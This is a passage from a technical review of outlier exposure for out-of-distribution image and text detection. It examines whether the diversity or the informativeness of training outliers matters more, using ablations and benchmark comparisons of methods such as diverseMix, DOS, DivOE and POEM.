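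The run without mixing is the better baseline. On CIFAR-100, diverseMix gains 7.8 points over it, rather than the 10.7 implied by the main table. On CIFAR-10, using this baseline raises the gain from 2.7 points to 3.5.

On CIFAR-100, ordinary mixup accounts for 3.7 points of the 7.8-point improvement, and weighting the blends by score accounts for the other 4.1. On CIFAR-10, mixup accounts for 1.4 points and the weighting for 2.1. More than half of the improvement on each dataset therefore comes from the weighting, the part of diverseMix that favours informative outliers.

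This division is only approximate, because the weighting also changes how evenly diverseMix blends the images. When two outliers have equal scores, diverseMix draws the mixing coefficient from $\text{Beta}(\alpha/2,\alpha/2)$, while ordinary mixup draws it from $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$. If both runs used the same $\alpha$, ordinary mixup produced more even blends. The ablation also doesn't include a run that favours the easier outlier in each pair, which would show whether the preference for hard outliers matters.

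CutMix does barely better than unmixed outliers on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. It also combines the content of two outliers, so the theorem doesn't explain why it does so much worse than mixup. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for MixOE, where the cut version was usually better for near novelties.

Yao and colleagues also tried changes that preserve the content of each outlier. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 19.9% with Gaussian noise, 19.1% with Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, and 24.4% with colour jitter, which changes its colours. All three are worse than the 16.3% for unchanged outliers. (The paper's appendix gives different figures for CutMix and colour jitter, so those two results are less certain.)

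These results support the claim that new content matters more than superficial variation. But they also show that a wider range of training images can make detection worse, which is consistent with the theorem because it limits only the worst case. Random noise improved results in the DivOE experiments, so its effect evidently depends on the settings.

Yao and colleagues report that diverseMix helps with the uniform penalty and the absent-category loss as well as the energy loss.

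### New content from image generators

An image generator can add objects that are missing from the pool, instead of combining the ones already there. Dream-OOD, a 2023 method described in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), does this with a diffusion model that generates images from text. It trains an image encoder so that the features of known images match the diffusion model's representations of their class names. It then samples new features away from the known ones, and the diffusion model turns these new features into images.

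100,000 images from Dream-OOD gave an FPR95 of 40.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 54.3% for 300,000 real outliers. AUROC was slightly lower with the generated images, at 90.2% against 91.3%. The generated outliers reduced false positives at the FPR95 threshold without improving the overall ranking, so it isn't clear that they are better than real ones.

Generated images are not necessarily diverse in Yao and colleagues' sense. Sun and Liu's optimal-transport method generates images with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, but prompts it with the name of the original known class. Its random changes to the features are small, with a standard deviation of 0.012 on vectors of length 1. The method seems better suited to producing odd versions of known classes than entirely new kinds of object.

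Other methods use text to specify new content. *RODEO* adds defect descriptions to the names of known objects and uses the resulting prompts, such as "broken screw", to guide a diffusion model. The outliers differ meaningfully from the known class but stay close to it, which suits industrial inspection.

Multimodal language models, which process both images and text, can also propose outliers. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) introduces MM-OOD, which shows such a model known images and asks what else might appear. The suggestions stay close to the known images, so they help with near novelties but not far ones. For far novelties, MM-OOD instead asks for ideas using text alone, generates images of them, and shows the model those images to get more detailed suggestions. Showing the model known images makes its proposals more relevant but less varied, much as selecting hard outliers can fill a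 batch with animals.

A developer who replaces a pool of outliers with a generator still depends on what the generator learned to produce. *GOOD* (2025) uses gradients from a classifier to steer a diffusion model towards unfamiliar images during generation. This avoids the separate training that Dream-OOD needs to match image features to text, but the paper acknowledges that the pretrained diffusion model may limit the diversity of the results.

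*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) comes closest to adding classes in the way the diverseMix theorem describes. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual on a road, and Stable Diffusion paints them into street scenes. Removing 20 of the 90 outlier classes made detection worse, which the paper attributes to lower diversity. The larger set contains the smaller one, as the theorem requires, but the removed classes may have included some of the most informative objects.

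## Controlled tests of diversity against informativeness

The street-scene experiment may have changed diversity and informativeness together. A controlled test would vary one property and hold the other fixed. This is hard, partly because researchers measure diversity in different ways, and a set that looks diverse by one measure can look narrow by another.

### Four measures of diversity

Jiang and colleagues use the mean nearest-neighbour distance and the Calinski–Harabasz index. For $n$ outliers in $k$ clusters, the usual form of the index is

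$$\text{CH}=\frac{B/(k-1)}{W/(n-k)}$$

$W$ is the sum of the squared distances from each outlier to the centre of its cluster. $B$ is the sum of the squared distances from each cluster's centre to the centre of the whole set, with each squared distance multiplied by the number of outliers in that cluster.

Zhu and colleagues split a set into two halves, $P$ and $Q$, and measure the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them:

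$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\big\lVert\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\phi(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,\phi(y)\big\rVert$$

Here $\phi$ turns each outlier into a list of features. If $\phi(x)=x$, the MMD is the distance between the averages of the two halves. Yao and colleagues use the number of semantic classes.

Suppose each outlier has a single feature, so that we can place it on a line. The measures disagree about these two invented sets:

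| Measure | Two lynxes at 0 and 1, two vans at 10 and 11 | Four lynxes at 0, 4, 8 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 1 | 4 |
| Calinski–Harabasz index, two clusters | 200 | 8 |
| Semantic classes | 2 | 1 |
| MMD between halves, $\phi(x)=x$ | 0, 1 or 10 | 0, 4 or 8 |

The nearest-neighbour distance favours the four lynxes, while the Calinski–Harabasz index and the class count favour the mixed set. The MMD could favour either, depending on how we split each set.

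If the split is random, both halves come from the same distribution, so the MMD between them shrinks towards zero as they grow, however widely the set is spread. Three of the four methods Zhu and colleagues measured have values that look like sampling noise. On CIFAR-100, the MMD between halves was 0.059 for plain outlier exposure and 0.056 for both NTOM and ATOM, but 0.113 for DivOE.

A split between altered and unaltered outliers would explain DivOE's higher value. If the gradient steps move the average features by a distance $\Delta$, the altered half is $\Delta$ away from the unaltered half, but the whole set is only $\Delta/2$ away from the original outliers because half of it hasn't moved. The MMD between the halves should therefore be about twice the MMD between the whole set and the originals. Zhu and colleagues report 0.113 and 0.053 on CIFAR-100, and 0.304 and 0.118 on CIFAR-10,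 which fits fairly well. They don't say how they split the sets, but if this explanation is right, their measure shows how far the gradient steps moved the images and is little evidence of how widely the set is spread.

They measure informativeness by the MMD between the new outliers and the originals. This is also doubtful, because moving outliers away from the known classes would raise the MMD too. When they increased DivOE's perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.15, the MMD rose from 0.021 to 0.029, but the altered outliers were barely harder for the classifier. The outlier loss and the reject-class probability measure informativeness more directly.

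### Outliers from one cluster or six

Jiang and colleagues used a pretrained network to sort TI-300K into six clusters, then trained CIFAR-100 classifiers on sets of equal size, including one from a single cluster and another drawn equally from all six. FPR95 was much lower with six clusters, although the paper shows this only in a plot.

The two sets may also differ in their distance from the known classes. If the single cluster contained mostly posters and logos, for example, its outliers would be easy to distinguish from the known classes as well as similar to each other. Jiang and colleagues don't report how difficult the cluster was. They could have trained a separate classifier on each of the six clusters and averaged the results, since the six narrow sets together would be about as difficult as the mixed one.

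Drawing equally from six large clusters is also similar to drawing at random from the whole pool. The experiment therefore shows that a very narrow set is harmful, but not that spreading a random selection more evenly would help.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues reduced the number of clusters in DOS below the usual 64, and detection got worse. They don't explain how they filled the batch when there were fewer clusters than places in it. If each cluster still supplied one outlier, 16 clusters would give the classifier 16 outliers per batch instead of 64, and the smaller number might explain the result. If each cluster supplied several, DOS would move closer to greedy selection, and the batch would be harder but less varied. The result would then be good evidence that losing variety can hurt detection more than harder outliers help it.

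### Fewer images or fewer classes

Yao and colleagues varied the outlier pool, ImageNet-RC, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. When they kept all the classes and reduced the number of images in steps to 10% of the original, detection on CIFAR-100 stayed fairly stable. They then kept the pool at that size and reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to 100, and every method they tested got significantly worse. The paper plots these results, averaged over three runs, but doesn't list the exact values.

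The class-count test keeps the total at about 128,000 images, so the number of images per class rises from 128 to about 1,280 as the number of classes falls. This avoids a problem with the early experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, where more classes may also have meant more images.

Yao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the classes, so we can't tell whether difficulty also stayed constant. A random choice would keep the average difficulty about the same, although a single draw of 100 classes might include unusually few that resemble the known ones. If the choice was random, and especially if they drew new classes for each run, this test is probably the best evidence for diversity in any of the papers on the main methods.

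Even the smallest pool in the pool-size test was large, so the number of images may still matter in smaller pools. Yao and colleagues' training draws about 5 million outliers, so each image appears about 4 times with the full pool and 39 times with the smallest. That repetition evidently did little harm. Zhu and colleagues tried much smaller pools, taken from the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 for plain outlier exposure was 26.7% with 50,000 outliers, 33.6% with 5,000 and 38.4% with 1,000. If they chose the images at random, even the smallest set had about five per class, so nearly all the classes were still present. But there was less variety within each class, which a class count doesn't measure.

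### Altering half the outliers or all of them

Zhu and colleagues also tested diversity against informativeness by changing the share of outliers that DivOE alters. On CIFAR-100, altering half of them with the standard perturbation gave an FPR95 of 24.80%, altering all of them gave 43.18%, and plain outlier exposure gave 27.67%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 11.66%, 22.05% and 13.76%, in the same order. They call the half-altered set "diversified" and the fully altered one "informative", and conclude that diversity is the better goal.

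Their results for other perturbation strengths suggest a different explanation. The table gives FPR95 for a separate set of runs, in which plain outlier exposure had 13.6% on CIFAR-10 and 27.3% on CIFAR-100:

| Strength $\varepsilon$ | CIFAR-10, half altered | CIFAR-10, all altered | CIFAR-100, half altered | CIFAR-100, all altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 12.9% | 12.1% | 25.6% | 25.0% |
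| 0.01 | 12.3% | 11.6% | 29.1% | 30.5% |
| 0.05 | 11.7% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 43.2% |
| 0.125 | 12.1% | 25.7% | 24.9% | 49.7% |

At the lowest strength, altering every outlier beats both plain outlier exposure and altering half of them. On CIFAR-10, this is also true at a strength of 0.01. Altering every outlier therefore hurts only when the perturbations are strong, probably because the training outliers no longer look enough like ordinary photographs.

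The results on the individual test sets support this. With all outliers altered at a strength of 0.05, the CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 61.0% of cropped LSUN scenes, compared with 4.8% for plain outlier exposure and 12.5% when half were altered. The experiment thus mainly shows that strong perturbations do harm when no unaltered outliers remain. Adding random noise of the same size to every outlier would help show whether the harm comes from the images being hard or being unnatural, but Zhu and colleagues don't report such a run.

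DivOE's loss, as printed, may weight outliers twice as heavily as plain outlier exposure does, which could also have affected the comparison. The extra weight arises only when a batch contains both altered and unaltered outliers, so it would apply to the half-altered run but not the fully altered one.

The printed loss would also explain why the altered share hardly matters below one half. At a strength of 0.05, altering a tenth of the outliers gave an FPR95 of 23.5% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than altering half. The printed loss gives the altered and unaltered groups equal total weight whatever their sizes, so both sets are effectively half-and-half mixtures. If every image counted equally, altering a tenth would add much less variance than altering half. Mixing shares $r$ and $1-r$ of two equally spread groups, with centres $\Delta$ apart, adds $r(1-r)\Delta^2$ to the variance, which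 is $0.09\Delta^2$ for a tenth and $0.25\Delta^2$ for a half.

Varying the strength within a batch didn't help much either. Altering a quarter of the outliers at 0.01 and another quarter at 0.125 gave 26.5%, between the results for using each strength alone on half the batch.

### Varying the difficulty of the outliers

Changing the direction of the gradient steps tests informativeness more cleanly, because the starting images, their number and the limit on each change stay the same. FPR95 was 2.6 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 when the steps made outliers harder rather than easier. These differences are modest but hard to attribute to diversity.

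Zhu and colleagues varied difficulty more in an experiment they describe as a test of diversity. They ranked Tiny-ImageNet using POEM's boundary score and built five sets of 50,000 outliers. Each contained the 40,000 images furthest from the boundary, plus 10,000 from a different part of the ranking. The set with the 10,000 most informative images worked best. They call it the most diverse because its scores cover the widest range, but they designed the sets to differ in the difficulty of the added images.

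Two of their other experiments show how much the difficulty of the outliers can matter. With 50,000 outliers and CIFAR-10 as the known data, plain outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 12.6% when they didn't single out easy images and 19.9% when they used the least informative ones. With only 1,000 outliers that weren't singled out as easy, the FPR95 was 16.7%, still better than with 50,000 of the least informative. Some of this difference may come from lost variety, since keeping only images far from the boundary could remove whole kinds of object. They also filled the batches differently in the two experiments.

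The same paper contains something close to a factorial test, in which each property varies with and without the other. Zhu and colleagues ran it to compare ways of transforming outliers. They combined informative selection with ordinary mixup between outliers, which adds new content. The table shows average FPR95:

| Penalty and known data | Random outliers | Informative selection | Mixup | Both |
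|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, CIFAR-10 | 13.6% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 12.3% |
| Uniform, CIFAR-100 | 27.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 25.4% |
| Energy, CIFAR-10 | 18.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Energy, CIFAR-100 | 27.5% | 25.6% | 25.3% | 24.5% |

The rows for the uniform penalty use NTOM's selection rule, and those for the energy loss use POEM's. Using both selection and mixup gave the best result every time. Selection helped slightly more than mixup with the uniform penalty, but mixup helped more with the energy loss, especially on CIFAR-10. However, several of these differences are too small to trust without repeated runs.

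Mixup is an imperfect stand-in for diversity because it may also change how difficult the outliers are. CutMix, which also combines the content of two outliers, made detection worse in five of the six comparisons with unmixed outliers.

Greedy selection helped a little here, whereas in the DOS experiments it did worse than random selection. One possible reason is that NTOM kept 50,000 outliers from a pool of only 100,000, so greedy selection couldn't narrow the pool much. With TI-300K, the same number of outliers could be as little as a sixth of the candidates.

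### When each property helps

The theorems about these methods don't show whether diversity or informativeness matters more, because POEM's theorem has no separate regions to cover and the diverseMix theorem has no term for difficulty. A small example shows how the two properties can work together. As in the earlier example, let the known data lie between 4 and 6, with novelties spread evenly over the rest of the range from 0 to 10. Each detector accepts a single interval that includes the known data and excludes the training outliers.

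| Training outliers | Worst detector accepts | Novelties accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, on one side: 6.1, 6.2, 6.3, 6.4 | 0 to 6.1 | 51% |
| Easy, on both sides: 1, 2, 8, 9 | 2 to 8 | 50% |
| Hard, on both sides: 3.8, 3.9, 6.1, 6.2 | 3.9 to 6.1 | 2.5% |

Hard outliers tighten the boundary only on the side where they lie, while easy outliers leave it loose even when they cover both sides. The benefit of making the outlier set more diverse depends on how informative it already is, and vice versa.

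On CIFAR-100 with TI-300K, DOS had an FPR95 of 24.4%, against 39.9% for random selection, and greedy selection did worst. The order was the same on ImageNet-10 with CLIP, a large pretrained model, where DOS had 3.4%, random selection 5.7% and greedy selection 7.4%. DOS chooses outliers about as hard as those from greedy selection, so the gap between these two is reasonable evidence that variety helps once the outliers are hard. The gap between DOS and random selection could come from variety or hardness, so one further run to separate them would be very useful.

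Jiang and colleagues don't report a run that clusters each group of candidates as DOS does but then picks a random outlier from each cluster. Their set drawn equally from six clusters comes close, but they compare its detection performance only with that of a set drawn from one cluster. If the missing run gave an FPR95 of 25%, clustering would explain nearly all of DOS's lead over random selection, whereas 38% would mean that most of the lead depends on choosing the hardest member of each cluster.

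Clustering alone may add little to random selection. Suppose a pool contains 64 equally common kinds of image. A random batch of 64 misses about 37% of them, while a batch with one image of each kind misses none. But different random batches miss different kinds, so after ten batches the probability that a particular kind has never appeared is about 1 in 24,000. An epoch on CIFAR-100 has 782 batches, so random selection covers all the common kinds early in training. Clustering could still help if some kinds are rare in the pool or if training benefits from having many kinds in the same batch. Greedy selection should benefit more from clustering, because it can keep selecting the same kinds.

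### Tests in later work

Work from 2025 and 2026 often changes diversity and informativeness together. In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, for example, an improvement over random selection could come from choosing informative outliers or from dividing them evenly among three types.

*RODEO* comes closer to separating diversity from informativeness. Its image generator starts from known images, which should keep the outliers close to the known data, and follows text prompts, which can introduce new content. The full method worked better than versions that used only the images or only the text. This fits the idea that diversity and informativeness complement each other, although removing either input may also make the generated images less realistic.

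Shen and colleagues suggest that their reconstruction method does not depend solely on a diverse pool, because it still lowered FPR95 when they replaced ImageNet-21K with 800 ImageNet classes. They also reduced the known classes from 1,000 to 100 in that experiment, so the narrower pool was not the only change.

The time-series benchmark in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) has a similar problem. Detectors train on near outliers when the test novelties are far, and vice versa, which keeps the test data out of training. The near group often has fewer datasets and examples, and the paper presents this difference as a way to study sensitivity to pool size. But switching groups also changes how close the outliers are to the known data and which novelties the detector faces. A cleaner design would reduce the number of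 examples within one group, then reduce the number of datasets while keeping the number of examples fixed, as Yao and colleagues did with images and classes.

Some applications have too few outliers for such a test. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults from the sounds of industrial machines. Recordings of normal operation are easy to collect, but faults are rare, so a varied set of fault recordings is much harder to obtain. The paper argues that a detector should adapt to however many outliers are available.

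## Why the ranking of methods changes between benchmarks

On CIFAR-100, plain outlier exposure (OE) has an FPR95 of 10.0% in one published experiment and 47.1% in another. That range is wider than any improvement over OE in the papers that introduced DOS, DivOE, DAL and diverseMix. Their average FPR95 figures for CIFAR-100 are:

| Paper and pool | OE | Energy loss | Hardest outliers | POEM | Paper's own method |
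|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS, TI-300K | 47.1% | 37.7% | 50.2% | 55.7% | 24.4% |
| DOS, ImageNet-RC | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| DivOE, Tiny-ImageNet | 27.7% | 27.9% | 27.6% | 26.5% | 24.8% |
| DAL, 80 Million Tiny Images | 43.1% | 36.3% | 37.8% | 34.8% | 29.7% |
| diverseMix, ImageNet-RC | 19.5% | 19.3% | 18.8% | 15.1% | 8.5% |

"Hardest outliers" means ATOM in the DAL paper and NTOM in the others. Each paper's own method ranks first, but the order of the other methods changes. POEM ranks last with TI-300K and second in the other four rows.

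The experiments differ in several ways besides the pool:

| Paper | Network | Training with outliers | Test collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOS | DenseNet | 100 epochs from scratch | Six |
| DivOE | WideResNet | 10 epochs of fine-tuning | Five, without SVHN |
| DAL | WideResNet | 50 epochs of fine-tuning (10 for OE) | Five, with one version of LSUN |
| diverseMix | DenseNet | 100 epochs from scratch | The same six as DOS |

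The familiarity scores differ too. OE, DivOE and DAL use MSP, POEM uses energy, and NTOM and DOS use the reject class.

### What a different pool changes

The two DOS rows have the same network, training schedule and test collections, so the 37-point difference in OE's FPR95 comes from the pool. The pool's size alone is unlikely to be the reason, because OE's results are similar with 80 Million Tiny Images and TI-300K, even though the former is over 250 times as large.

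The averages also conceal what each pool teaches the classifier. Three test collections appear in all of these experiments, and OE's FPR95 on them was:

| Paper and pool | Textures | Places365 | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOS, TI-300K | 57.0% | 54.7% | 48.6% |
| DAL, 80 Million Tiny Images | 50.4% | 54.3% | 48.0% |
| DivOE, Tiny-ImageNet | 54.3% | 77.2% | 0.1% |
| DOS, ImageNet-RC | 8.8% | 30.9% | 0.0% |

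Tiny-ImageNet gives a much lower average than the two Tiny Images pools, but it is no better on Textures and much worse on Places365. Its advantage comes from iSUN and the two versions of LSUN, where OE accepts less than 5% of the images. The ranking of methods on the DivOE benchmark therefore depends mostly on their results on Textures and Places365.

ImageNet-RC is the only one of these pools that works well for Textures. Yao and colleagues make it by shrinking ImageNet photographs to 64×64 pixels and cropping a random 32×32 patch from each. A patch covers a quarter of the photograph, so it may often show fur, leaves or cloth instead of a whole object. This could explain the good results on Textures.

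POEM's poor result with TI-300K may be due more to its settings than to its selection rule. Jiang and colleagues ran it with default parameters, and its ordinary accuracy was only 63.4%, compared with 72.4% when it used ImageNet-RC. Choosing somewhat unhelpful outliers seems unlikely to lower accuracy by nine points, so training probably went wrong.

### Reversals on CIFAR-10

The order changes on CIFAR-10 as well:

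| Paper | OE | Energy loss | POEM | MixOE | DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivOE | 13.8% | 18.2% | 17.8% | 13.6% | 11.7% |
| DAL | 4.7% | 3.5% | 2.8% | – | – |
| diverseMix | 9.7% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 14.5% | 11.4% |

DivOE's FPR95 is 2.1 points better than OE's in the DivOE paper but 1.8 points worse in the diverseMix paper. DivOE scores almost the same in both, so the reversal comes from OE's better result in the diverseMix paper. Yao and colleagues give standard deviations for DivOE and MixOE but not for OE, so the OE figure may be one of those they took from the POEM paper. If so, the two methods were run under different conditions, and the reversal is weak evidence against DivOE.

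POEM uses the energy loss, and its rank relative to OE follows that of the energy loss. Both do worse than OE in the DivOE experiments and better in the other two papers. The short fine-tuning may also hurt POEM, which draws a new model once per epoch and so gets only ten draws, compared with a hundred in a full training run.

MixOE roughly matches OE on CIFAR-10 in the DivOE paper but trails it by almost five points in the diverseMix paper. On CIFAR-100, MixOE trails OE by about eight points in both papers. Zhu and colleagues attribute MixOE's weakness on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to its design, which targets narrow classes such as bird species.

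diverseMix's lead over POEM is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues removed the black border from cropped LSUN, so the comparison is fairer without that collection. On the other five, with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-RC, diverseMix averages 8.6%, while POEM averages 8.3% and DOS 3.8% in Jiang and colleagues' runs. The networks and number of epochs match, but the batch sizes differ. In this comparison, diverseMix no longer has the 6.6-point lead over POEM that its paper reports, and DOS is clearly ahead of both.

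### Near and far novelties

Most of the collections in these averages contain far novelties. Yao and colleagues also tested near ones, using 200 ImageNet classes as known data and the other 800 as the pool. The near novelties come from SSB-hard, which has 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, a small set that researchers checked by hand. The far novelties come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of web photographs. FPR95 was:

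| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 70.4% | 54.5% |
| ODIN, no outliers | 69.1% | 50.9% |
| OE | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| MixOE | 68.4% | 50.5% |
| diverseMix | 59.8% | 48.6% |

OE greatly improves the detection of near novelties but not of far ones. For far novelties, it does worse than ODIN, a scoring method that slightly perturbs each input and needs no outliers. DiverseMix keeps almost all of OE's benefit for near novelties and lowers FPR95 by 6.4 points for far ones.

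MixOE helps more with far novelties than with near ones here, the opposite of its results on birds and aircraft. This may be because the 800 unused ImageNet classes in the outlier pool probably include many objects similar to the near novelties, so the pool already supplies the kind of outliers that MixOE creates by blending.

The ranking also depends on the mix of near and far novelties in the test. With the threshold fixed, the overall FPR95 is an average of the FPR95 on near novelties and on far ones, weighted by the share of each. OE's FPR95 is 9.3 points lower than MixOE's on near novelties and 4.4 points higher on far ones, so MixOE does better overall if more than about 68% of novelties are far. DiverseMix does better than OE once far novelties exceed about 10%. The published average weights five collections equally, so 60% of its weight is on far novelties.

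In the DAL paper, POEM similarly beats OE on the main CIFAR-10 test collections but not on the nearer CIFAR-100 images.

On the full ImageNet task, some methods that use no outliers beat most of those that do. Shen and colleagues report an FPR95 of 49.5% for Mahalanobis++, which measures how far an input's features lie from the known classes. That is over 10 points better than OE, POEM, MixOE and DivOE, but the figures for these four match those in the DivOE paper, so they are not a new test. Mahalanobis++ does well on far novelties (27.9%) but poorly on near ones (71.2%). Shen and colleagues' own method, which learns from outliers, had 31.5% on far novelties and 41.2% on near ones.

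### Independent benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* tests about 40 methods under common conditions, with a ResNet-18 that trains for 100 epochs on each of the smaller tasks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report AUROC, so higher is better:

| Known classes | Near, MSP | Near, OE | Far, MSP | Far, OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
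| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when the test novelties resemble them. On CIFAR-100, OE has the highest AUROC of any method on near novelties, but G-ODIN, which trains without outliers, does better on far novelties, with an AUROC of 85.7%.

MixOE scores 88.7% for near novelties on CIFAR-10 and 81.0% on CIFAR-100, hardly better than MSP. Jingyang Zhang is the first author of both the MixOE paper and the benchmark paper, so the benchmark is not fully independent of MixOE. Any bias would probably favour MixOE, though, which makes its poor result more convincing.

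The paper compares only four methods that use outliers. It leaves out DOS, POEM, DivOE, DAL and diverseMix, so it can't show how these methods rank. Wan and colleagues later tested DAL with a similar pool and found little of its original advantage.

Results can differ even on a shared benchmark. Yao and colleagues followed the *OpenOOD* settings for ImageNet-200, with the same type of network, pool, number of epochs and batch size. In their runs, OE raised AUROC for far novelties from 88.8% to 90.5%, but in *OpenOOD v1.5*, OE lowered it from 90.1% to 89.0%. For near novelties, OE raised AUROC by 4.1 points in their runs and by 1.5 in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Other settings, such as the weight of the outlier penalty, may explain the difference.

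Most benchmarks also leave out familiar objects whose appearance has changed, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues counted such images as known data, near AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10% for most detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that OE reduced classification accuracy on changed images by over 10%. A method that ranks highly on a standard benchmark can therefore be a poor choice if lighting or image quality varies in use.

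### Overlap between training and test data

An outlier pool that contains the test classes makes detection much easier. This happened in the first version of *OpenOOD*, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues say it turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 uses separate classes for the pool, validation and testing. The researchers left outlier methods out of the full ImageNet benchmark, partly because they could not easily find a pool that didn't overlap with the test data. ImageNet-21K, the pool in the DivOE paper, is also the source of SSB-hard, so developers who use both need to remove the shared classes.

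Researchers disagree on whether overlap is a mistake. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that the usual formulation of OE allows it, but argues that a fair test should not.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute OE's high near AUROC on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between the outlier pool and the Tiny-ImageNet test photographs. The two sets have separate classes, but both come from ImageNet.

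The pool can also overlap with the known classes. ImageNet-RC includes some of the CIFAR classes, and Yao and colleagues argue that a randomly cropped patch is unlikely to contain the object. This seems optimistic, because a patch from a photo of a dog may still show the dog's head.

The SCOOD benchmark deliberately includes some images of known classes in its unlabelled pool. As *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains, this means a detector has to learn differences in content, not just recognise which dataset an image came from.

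### Tuning

The new method in a paper often gets more tuning than the methods it is compared with. Wang and colleagues searched over five of DAL's settings, and the values they list allow 7,200 combinations. For the other methods, they used the suggested settings with a common network.

DAL's settings were chosen on validation data from the known classes and the auxiliary pool. This keeps the test novelties out of the search, but it fits poorly with the theory behind DAL, in which the radius is meant to cover the difference between the training outliers and the test novelties. Validation outliers from the pool have the same distribution as the training outliers, so that difference is missing from the validation data. The search can therefore show that a radius is harmful, but not how much it protects against unfamiliar novelties.

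DiverseMix depends heavily on its temperature. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 15.6% at a temperature of 1, 10.3% at 5, 8.5% at the chosen value of 10 and 9.5% at 20. Unmixed outliers gave 16.3%, so a poor choice of temperature can remove nearly all the benefit of mixing. The right value also depends on the score. For ImageNet-200, where the score was MSP instead of energy, Yao and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1. They recommend choosing the temperature on validation outliers, which could be a subset of the pool.

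*OpenOOD v1.5* takes its validation novelties from classes that appear in neither the pool nor the test set, which is closer to real use. For CIFAR, however, these are 20 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, which also supplies near novelties for the test, so tuning may favour methods that do well on those.

### Strong pretrained models

Jiang and colleagues tested whether outliers still help a model that has already learned from a very broad set of images. They fine-tuned CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, for ten epochs on ImageNet-10. FPR95 fell sharply for every method:

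| Method | Network trained from scratch | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN, no outliers | 56.5% | 9.5% |
| OE | 23.8% | 4.1% |
| Random outliers, absent-category loss | 28.5% | 5.7% |
| NTOM | 52.6% | 7.4% |
| DOS | 20.7% | 3.4% |

DOS's lead over OE shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.7, but grows slightly as a share of OE's errors, from 13% to 17%. DOS has a lower FPR95 than OE on all four test collections. Jiang and colleagues give no standard deviations for the CLIP runs, so the small lead may not be reliable. The benefit of using outliers at all is much clearer, since OE accepts fewer than half as many novelties as ODIN.

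ImageNet-10 is a fairly easy test. It has only ten known classes, and the novel images are mostly scenes, textures, plants and animals. CLIP's pretraining data probably included many similar images, so they are novel only in that they fall outside the ten known classes.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested CLIP on the full ImageNet task without fine-tuning or outliers. It did much better than an ordinary supervised network on far novelties, but its results on near ones were mixed. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, beat the supervised network on both kinds after they trained a linear classifier on its features.

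diverseMix's gain over OE on ImageNet-200 was entirely on far novelties. If pretrained models already detect most of these, more varied outliers may add little. Testing DOS and diverseMix with CLIP or DINOv2 on near novelties would be more informative than another test on ImageNet-10.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares methods including OE and a reject class on photographs of plant diseases, using a network pretrained on ImageNet. OE fine-tunes the trained disease classifier, while the reject-class network starts from the ImageNet weights, because adding a class to a fine-tuned model disrupts its features. Any difference between their results could therefore come from the starting weights as well as the penalty.

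### Text and language models

Yao and colleagues also tried diverseMix on text. The known data were sentences from film reviews (SST), and the outliers came from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained a small recurrent network for 50 epochs, then fine-tuned it with outliers for five. Words can't be overlaid like pixels, so they mixed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network. FPR95, with standard deviations, was:

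| Test novelties | MSP | OE | diverseMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 52.6% | 27.1% ± 2.2 | 21.6% ± 4.5 |
| Multi30K | 76.0% | 35.7% ± 2.9 | 19.4% ± 3.8 |
| WMT16 | 68.7% | 14.3% ± 1.7 | 11.9% ± 3.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 83.0% | 5.4% ± 0.7 | 4.2% ± 3.0 |
| Average | 70.1% | 20.6% ± 1.6 | 14.3% ± 2.6 |

Nearly two thirds of the improvement over OE comes from Multi30K, a set of image descriptions. On WMT16 and Yelp, the difference is smaller than diverseMix's standard deviation. The experiment didn't test ordinary mixup or random noise in the embeddings, so it doesn't show whether new content or a simpler kind of variation caused the gain.

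These results may not carry over to large language models, which start with much broader knowledge of text. *AP-OOD* studies a more modern model, the pretrained summariser PEGASUS, with XSUM news articles as known data and C4, a large collection of web text, as the outlier pool. C4 covers far more subjects and styles than WikiText-2, so mixing its outliers might help less.
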